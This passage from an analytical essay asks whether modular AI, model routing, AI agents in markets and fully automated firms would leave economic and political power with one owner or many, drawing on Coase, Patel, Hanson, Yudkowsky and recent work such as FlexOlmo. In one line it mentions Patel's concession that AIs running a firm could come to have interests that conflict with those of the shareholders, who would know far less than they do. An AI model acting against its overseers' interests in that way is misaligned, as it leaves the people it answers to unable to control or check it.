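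The frozen partner in step 2 makes the parts work together. In a test with four experts, the merged model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when the owners' experts trained without the partner, and its mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

The operator withdraws an expert by deleting it and its row in the router, and the model then works without retraining. Suppose a token gives the news expert a score of 2, the public expert 1 and the mathematics expert 0, and the layer uses the two highest-scoring experts, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. The news expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the public expert 0.27. Without the news expert, the public expert gets 0.73 and the mathematics expert 0.27. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from their full model, it got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

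The contributors have a good reason to cooperate. On 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4 and the merged model, with seven added experts, averaged 52.4. Models that continued training on just one of the seven private collections averaged between 29.5 and 41.8, all worse than the public model they started from, because the extra training erased much of what that model had learned. Keeping the data apart does lower scores, however. In the smaller test, a model trained on all the data together, with twice as much computing, scored 51.5, while FlexOlmo scored 47.8.

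The researchers stood in for all seven owners, using collections of text such as news, code and Reddit posts, so the experiment tested the merging but not any bargaining over it. They also checked whether private text could be recovered from the weights. When they prompted the merged model with the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents, it reproduced 0.7% of them almost verbatim, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the collection.

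Ai2 (2025) tells data owners in a newsletter that they "can decide when their data is active in the model", but this depends on the operator's cooperation. The owner has handed over the expert's weights, so the operator decides whether to delete them, and nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded. A hospital that changes its mind would have to rely on its contract.

The hospital also could not easily keep its expert on its own computers. The model has 32 layers, and the router may choose the expert in any of them. If each call over the internet took 20 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer could need 32,000 calls in sequence, or almost 11 minutes of waiting. A data owner who wants to be able to shut off access would do better to rent out a complete model.

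FlexOlmo belongs to a larger family of methods that learn the routing after independent contributors have trained their experts. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* calls this approach "MoErging" and describes a survey of 29 such methods. Some train a classifier to pick experts, while others compare each query with a summary of every expert's training data, much as FlexOlmo does. Others learn a routing pattern for one target task or use no trained router. The choice affects how much contributors must reveal. Some methods require them to share their training data, which removes much of the benefit for a hospital that wants to keep its data private.

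Microsoft Research hopes that modular methods will let smaller groups contribute to large models and let operators remove a faulty or unlawful expert. But training the underlying foundation model still takes a great deal of computing. The maker of that model also has a less obvious influence over contributors, who must retrain their experts when the foundation changes because an expert trained beside one public model won't fit the next. The contributor really owns only its data, which it can use with any foundation model.

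### A market with a router in the middle

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this kind of routing to thousands of complete models from different makers. "Judge" models would score the others on qualities such as factual accuracy or legality. A router would then use the scores, the user's preferences and the cost to send each query to a suitable model. A legal question might go to a small firm's model that keeps up with recent case law.

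Quirke and colleagues see routing between models with different owners as a remedy for concentrated power. They argue that a few companies dominate because training a leading general model is so expensive and because users prefer one interface that does everything. A small developer with an excellent legal model therefore struggles to find customers. A router could send it customers who don't know it exists, and Quirke and colleagues compare the resulting spread of influence to the checks and balances of the US Constitution. Quirke and several co-authors work for Martian, which sells model routing, so they would benefit if the idea were widely adopted.

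The proposal deals with the second cause of concentration better than the first, since routing doesn't make a leading general model cheaper to train. It could also create a new center of power. Suppose one company's router handled 80% of queries. That company could take away most of a legal model's customers by dropping the model from its approved list, and it would lose only one supplier out of thousands. The router's owner needs each specialist less as their number grows. Drexler's warning about a model specialized in orchestration also applies here. Quirke and colleagues want independent judges and open evaluation, which would help, but small developers would be safer still if users could easily change routers.

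### Six cases

The four questions about who holds, directs and can replace a part give different answers for these arrangements:

| Part | Who holds the weights and computers? | Who sets the objective? | Can it refuse or leave? | Can the rest replace it at will? | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in an MoE model | The model's owner | The owner, through training | No | Yes, by retraining | Internal |
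| Subagent of one developer | The developer | The orchestrator, for the developer | Not for long | Yes, with a fresh copy | Internal |
| Downloaded open-weight model | The user | The user, starting from the maker's training | No, but the maker can withhold later versions | Usually | Internal after the download |
| Withdrawable FlexOlmo expert | The operator, while the data owner keeps a copy | The data owner in training, the operator in use | Only if the operator honors the agreement | Only if someone else has similar data | Mostly internal, with an outside supply of data |
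| Rival's model, rented through an interface | The rival | The customer, within the rival's rules | Yes, the rival can end the service | Depends on the substitutes | External |
| Two competing developers' general models | Each developer holds its own | Each developer | Yes | Neither relies on the other | External ownership, little specialization |

The MoE expert and the subagent are clear cases because one party makes all the decisions about each. The maker of an open-weight model can choose not to publish it, but once a user has downloaded it, the user can run it, retrain it toward a different objective or delete it. The maker can then impose only those restrictions that can be enforced through the license and the courts. After the download, the model has the same position in the user's system as one trained in-house.

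The FlexOlmo expert is harder to classify. It is as internal as any other expert while the merged model runs, but its data owner has power from outside the system because it controls text that the operator has never seen and may need again for the next version. The operator can do without any one of several hospitals with similar records, but an organization with the only records of a rare disease can set terms each time the operator wants an updated expert.

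Of all the parts of a larger system, a rented model most clearly passes the test of independent control, because its owner can refuse and make the refusal last. Passing this test alone does not make the owner a pole.

The two competing developers show that independence does not require specialization. Both may sell general models that do nearly the same things, and neither needs anything from the other. Whether they are separate poles depends on who has power over them. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, then relaxed the controls about two weeks later after working with the company. The government could presumably do the same to another American developer. If it could shut both developers down at will, they would not be separate poles, but an American and a Chinese developer might still answer to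 different governments.

### How much a dependence is worth as evidence

A long list of makers behind one product is therefore poor evidence for a multipolar outcome. Better evidence would be a leading developer's dependence on a rival that can refuse to supply it and that it cannot replace in time. In the earlier calculation, such a finding had a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise the probability of a multipolar outcome from 50% to 75%.

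The ratio falls quickly when substitutes exist. A power on its way to dominance might well rent a rival's model for convenience if it could drop the model the next month. Suppose, again for illustration, that the probability of seeing such renting is 0.7 under the multipolar forecast and 0.6 under the unipolar one. The ratio is then about 1.17, and a 50% chance that the multipolar forecast is right rises only to 54%. For downloaded weights the two probabilities might be equal, in which case the observation would not favor either forecast.

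A substitute helps only if it is ready in time. OpenAI's 76 days' notice gave Cursor ample time to move its users to other models. The same refusal without notice, during a contest that could be decided in a few weeks, might do serious harm even if a good substitute was only three months away. A supplier's threat should therefore count for more when replacing the supplier would take longer than the leader's advantage is likely to last.

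The strongest evidence would be a refusal that lastingly weakened a leading developer, or one that the developer made major concessions to reverse. The dispute over Cursor is at most weak evidence of this kind. OpenAI obtained new protections, but it supplied only a twentieth of the traffic and never carried out its threat.

The source of the substitutes also matters. If a customer can replace one supplier because four other independent developers sell something as good, the existence of several capable parties is direct evidence for the multipolar forecast, even though no single supplier has much leverage. If the substitute is the customer's own model, that is evidence against the forecast, because the customer is learning to manage alone. Cursor had both kinds of substitute. One way to separate them is to ask what would happen if every outside supplier refused at once. By the middle of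 August, SpaceX owned both Grok 4.5 and Composer 2.5, so it could have rebuilt SQLite without outside suppliers for the $1,928 that the Grok run had cost, or perhaps for less with Composer as the worker.

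## Whether specialization inside a system leads to fewer or more owners

Specialization inside a system could change how many powers there are, even if it is poor evidence of the current number. A company that gets better at dividing work internally may take over jobs it used to pay other firms to do, while one that can easily hire outside specialists may close its own department. AI could make both easier, so it is hard to guess whether the number will rise or fall, and the most useful theory about this is almost ninety years old.

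### Making a part or buying it

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why so many people work under a manager when prices can coordinate specialists without anyone in charge. He argued that a growing division of labor does not by itself favor firms over markets. Some of his contemporaries thought firms arose to coordinate increasingly specialized work, but he replied that the price system already does this.

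His own explanation was that using markets has costs. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, and sign a contract for each purchase. A long-term contract would save some of this work, but buyers rarely know in advance exactly what they will need. Employment solves this because a worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer decides the details later.

Coase argued that a firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. He thought that growth eventually makes organizing more expensive and leads managers to use resources less well, especially when a firm's activities are far apart or unlike one another. Specialization makes a firm's activities less alike, so it would normally help limit the firm's size. AI would have to weaken that limit before internal specialization could produce much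 larger firms.

Write c for what it costs a firm to produce a part itself and o for the cost of organizing that work. Write p for an outside supplier's production cost and m for the cost of using the market. The firm makes the part itself when

c + o < p + m.

Suppose an AI company needs a model that reviews contracts. A legal specialist could produce it for $60,000, while the company would need $70,000 because it knows less law. Organizing the work internally costs $30,000, and finding, negotiating with and checking an outside supplier costs $50,000. AI then lowers both of these last two costs:

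| | Cost of making | Cost of buying | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 70 + 30 = 100 | 60 + 50 = 110 | Making |
| Organizing cost falls 50%, market cost 80% | 70 + 15 = 85 | 60 + 10 = 70 | Buying |
| Organizing cost falls 80%, market cost 50% | 70 + 6 = 76 | 60 + 25 = 85 | Making |
| Both fall 80% | 70 + 6 = 76 | 60 + 10 = 70 | Buying |

The figures are in thousands of dollars. The company switches to buying if the market cost falls by at least $10,000 more than the organizing cost does. This happens in the last row, even though both costs fall by the same percentage, because the market cost started out larger. Once both costs are small, the company buys because the specialist knows the law better.

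Coase made the same point about the telephone in a footnote. The telephone helps managers run distant offices and also helps buyers reach sellers, so it makes firms smaller only if it lowers the cost of using markets more than it lowers the cost of organizing work inside a firm.

His theory explains how much a firm does for itself, which is a different matter from how many firms, or poles, there are.

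### Agents that search and negotiate

Much of the cost of using markets is human labor. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents might very cheaply learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. An agent can ask dozens of suppliers for quotes at once and keep negotiating for months. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect the boundary between making and buying to move significantly. If the cost of using markets falls further than the cost of organizing work inside a firm, the boundary should move toward buying, which leaves room for more owners.

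They also describe how cheap agents could make markets worse. If sending a tailored job application costs almost nothing, employers may receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. Sellers may respond to better-informed buyers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

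Shahidi and colleagues treat an agent's specialization and its ownership as independent. A general shopping agent may belong to the customer or to the store, and so may an agent that only handles travel. They call the store's version a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that bowling alleys provide. It may work better on the store's site, but it can steer customers toward the products the store prefers to sell. A few platforms could therefore control a market full of specialized agents.

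Drexler's case for more owners rests on what hospitals and engineering departments know, rather than on cheaper negotiation. *Orchestrating Intelligence* mentions fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further) as a cheap way for these organizations to contribute specialist models of any size. Drexler quotes the founder of DeepSeek, who expects specialized companies to provide foundation models and services, with "extensive specialization in every node". In the example above, if better tools cut the legal specialist's production cost from $60,000 to $45,000, buying would cost $95,000, less than making, even before AI changed anything else.

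In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give another reason for customers to want such specialists. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. But Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to stay sparse if deploying and connecting them remains expensive. They put some hope in shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, which help agents find tools and pass work to one another. These protocols can connect a company to an outside supplier or connect two of its own subagents, so they may lower both of Coase's costs.

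### A company run by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the case for larger firms. He imagines Google with AIs in every job, led by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The essay, which Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, relies on several things that digital workers could do but people can't.

The first is copying. A company with one outstanding AI engineer could run a million copies of it, and could afford to train the original thoroughly because the cost would be spread over all of them. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of the AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its software and handle every negotiation. Patel expects this to end the usual conflict between what employees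 want and what the company wants.

The second is merging. A human chief executive sees mostly summaries, while the central AI in Patel's company would send out specialized copies and then absorb what they learned. The copies could exchange internal representations, such as hidden states, instead of putting everything into words. Patel also thinks such a firm could reproduce itself, so that someone who built one excellent hardware company could start a hundred. Human companies reproduce badly because nobody can copy their culture.

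All this would weaken the limits that Coase thought would stop a firm from growing. The managers have enough attention for everything, and dissimilar activities are easier to run when each manager is a copy of the same mind with different training. Copying also reduces the outside specialist's advantage. If the AI company in the example could run a copy of an expert lawyer, its production cost might fall to the specialist's $60,000. It would then hire the specialist only if using the market cost less than organizing the work itself. Patel asks why a firm would ever pay another company's markup in that situation.

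Still, Patel does not conclude that one firm will take over the economy. A company needs an outside test of whether its plans work, and profits and losses provide one. A firm that grew too large might keep improving by its own measures while drifting from what customers want. Private data would also keep some firms separate. General Motors could run engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving records used to train it. Patel gives the whole scenario a 25% chance of being roughly right.

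The conclusion depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is loyalty, which Bostrom and Shulman also needed for their superorganisms. Patel concedes in a note that the conflict of interest could return between shareholders and the AIs that run the firm, because the AIs would know everything about the firm while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. The second is merging, which Hanson doubted could be done easily, and the full EMO model got only part of the benefit of its retrained experts.

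### How many users a large model needs

MoE models give large operators an advantage that does not depend on any of this. Batching saves the most when each expert processes many tokens every time a chip loads its weights. If a layer has n experts, uses k of them for each token and spreads the load evenly, then giving each expert t tokens requires a batch of

B = t × n ÷ k tokens.

The move to more and smaller experts has raised the number of users an operator needs to run a model cheaply. In an ordinary network, a batch of 100 tokens gives each layer 100 tokens to process. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 routed experts in each MoE layer, so it needs a batch of 3,200 tokens for each expert to receive 100 on average. Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896 experts, needs 5,600. A model writing an answer usually produces one token at a time for each conversation, so batches of this size require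 thousands of simultaneous conversations.

According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the smallest unit for processing prompts had 32 GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), and the smallest for generating text had 320. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU per hour, one unit of each kind would cost about $17,000 a day, or $6.2 million a year. A hospital with a few hundred questions a day would waste nearly all of that money, so it would do better to rent the model from a company that serves many customers.

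This is a good reason to expect fewer operators than users, but little reason to expect only one. Many companies can afford $6 million a year, and if the weights are public, several of them can sell access to the same model. An operator can also use a smaller cluster and accept a higher cost per token. Training a leading model is a much greater obstacle to new owners than running one.

### The 2008 dispute about trading knowledge

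Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI projects would trade with one another or develop what they needed by themselves. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against assuming that many minds can do the work of a better one. He argued that four chimpanzees don't equal a human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other don't equal one who has read all their papers and can connect the contents directly.

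Yudkowsky's next post, *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, criticized the future he thought Hanson expected, in which a large population of specialized AIs would trade knowledge and skills and improve together without any one of them pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky objected that human-level skill in a field such as biology depends on a whole mind. He compared an AI with only that skill to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He also described the mind as an economy of specialized parts that pass information around, without any selfish agents in it. Thus one of the best-known defenders of the idea that a single AI could become dominant already took internal specialization for granted.

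Yudkowsky's other objection was that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple and each forms its own concept of it, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". He thought this was a problem even for AIs running the same program, and much worse for AIs with different designs. Each project would therefore find it easier to do its own learning, and one could get far ahead without missing much from the others.

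Three days later, Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then converge. He thought academic AI projects were incompatible because researchers cared more about publishing papers than building real systems, and that commercial developers try harder to match standards. He argued that groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch. He also thought AI would need an enormous amount of accumulated knowledge, which no small project could produce alone.

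When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, Hanson used history to argue that a leader's advantage depends on how easily others can copy or trade with the leader. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely because the two groups could share little. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over territory and half through their neighbors copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects behaved more like species, which share genes internally but not with each other.

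Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right. Nearly all leading language models are now transformers, and developers use many of the same published methods, much as Hanson predicted. But developers still can't simply transfer what one model has learned to another trained separately. FlexOlmo's contributors could combine their experts only because they all started from the same public model. Yudkowsky was also right that broad ability would come before a market of narrow specialists, since the most capable systems so far have been general models.

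AI companies get around the language barrier between their models by selling services instead of the knowledge behind them. When one company's planner directs another company's workers, they exchange instructions and code without having to interpret each other's internal representations. This trade is already common, but it may be slower and less precise than the exchange Patel expects inside a firm, because copies of one model start with the same internal representations, while models from different companies have to use words. If communication through internal representations proves valuable, it could lower the cost of organizing work inside a firm much more than the cost of buying it from another.

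That advantage might not last. Drexler expects small add-on networks, called adapters, to connect the internal representations of separately trained models. If adapters work well between different companies' models, and the companies allow the access, outside specialists could become almost as easy to work with as copies.

### Lumpy innovations and lumpy tasks

How far one project can pull ahead also depends on the size of individual advances, which Hanson calls their lumpiness. A secret discovery that makes AI training 1% more efficient gives its developer little advantage, and competitors will probably have secrets of similar value. If the discovery makes training a hundred times more efficient, the developer may be able to get far ahead of them all. Hanson thinks advances this large are rare, which is his main reason for doubting that a small project could suddenly take over the world.

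In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) distinguishes this from a similar argument about tasks, which he attributes to Drexler. If AI can do its work through many narrow services, each service is less dangerous, and separate firms can often supply them. But a single system will do most of the work if it comes in large lumps that are inefficient to break up. The two kinds of lumpiness don't have to occur together, since a product could consist of a thousand services and still depend on one secret.

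Critics of Drexler expect individual AI systems to handle large groups of tasks. Hanson quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who argued that training a system to do a whole job usually works better than assembling it from designed components. Services that need similar abilities might also be cheaper to combine. Hanson compares this view with Marx and Engels's prediction that a few giant firms would run everything. Economists have since studied in detail when firms should make things themselves and when they should buy them, and most scholars no longer expect this outcome even if firms are unregulated. Firms usually do better to make something internally if it must fit closely with their central decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

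This record is useful, but it comes from firms run by people. Patel argues that AI would remove the problems that have kept human firms small, so the history is a good guide only if some of those problems remain. Hanson also lists reasons for large technology firms that have nothing to do with efficiency. For example, complying with regulations has a fixed cost, and governments tax and regulate exchanges between firms but not within them. Coase observed in 1937 that a sales tax encourages larger firms, because a firm can avoid the tax by making a part itself instead of buying it.

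Hanson and Yudkowsky later disagreed about how to interpret AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky took its successor, AlphaZero, as strong evidence against Hanson's view that AI must slowly accumulate what human civilization already knows. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, Hanson compared the advance to a big earthquake, which should not much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. He granted that two such advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

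### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent evidence for more owners is the falling price of AI. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and another that it has fallen by a factor of 13. They attribute this partly to competition, which requires several sellers. Even if costs fell only fourfold a year, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Genewein and colleagues expect customers to be able to buy at least the work AI does today from interchangeable suppliers.

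Cursor's history fits a trend toward fewer owners. Shahidi and colleagues left open whether companies that sell agents would eventually build their own foundation models, but warned that if they had to, the agent business would probably become as concentrated as the model business. Cursor developed its own models and then became part of SpaceX, which brought the tool and the models behind it closer to having a single owner. However, Cursor is only one company, and it still chose to buy models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

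Experiments with teams of agents also suggest that organizing costs may be falling sooner than market costs, since agents work better as one another's tools than as peers with separate goals. But Patel's frictionless firm is still some way off. An automated firm today would have coordination costs that rise with its size, because agents often fail to pool what they know and larger teams use more tokens for the same job.

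It is early to judge from any of this. Tomašev and colleagues note that electricity and information technology at first lowered measured productivity while companies reorganized around them, and raised it only later. The costs of using agents in 2026 may likewise be a poor guide to the costs after companies have rebuilt their operations.

The price evidence also doesn't cover the work that matters most for the number of poles. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for work that needs the best models, especially against an opponent, as in cyberdefense. Cheaper AI helps both attackers and defenders, so each side has a reason to spend more. A company can review contracts well with last year's model, which dozens of suppliers might compete to sell. But a state defending its power grid against a rival's newest model can't rely on that market and may have only a handful of developers to choose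 from.
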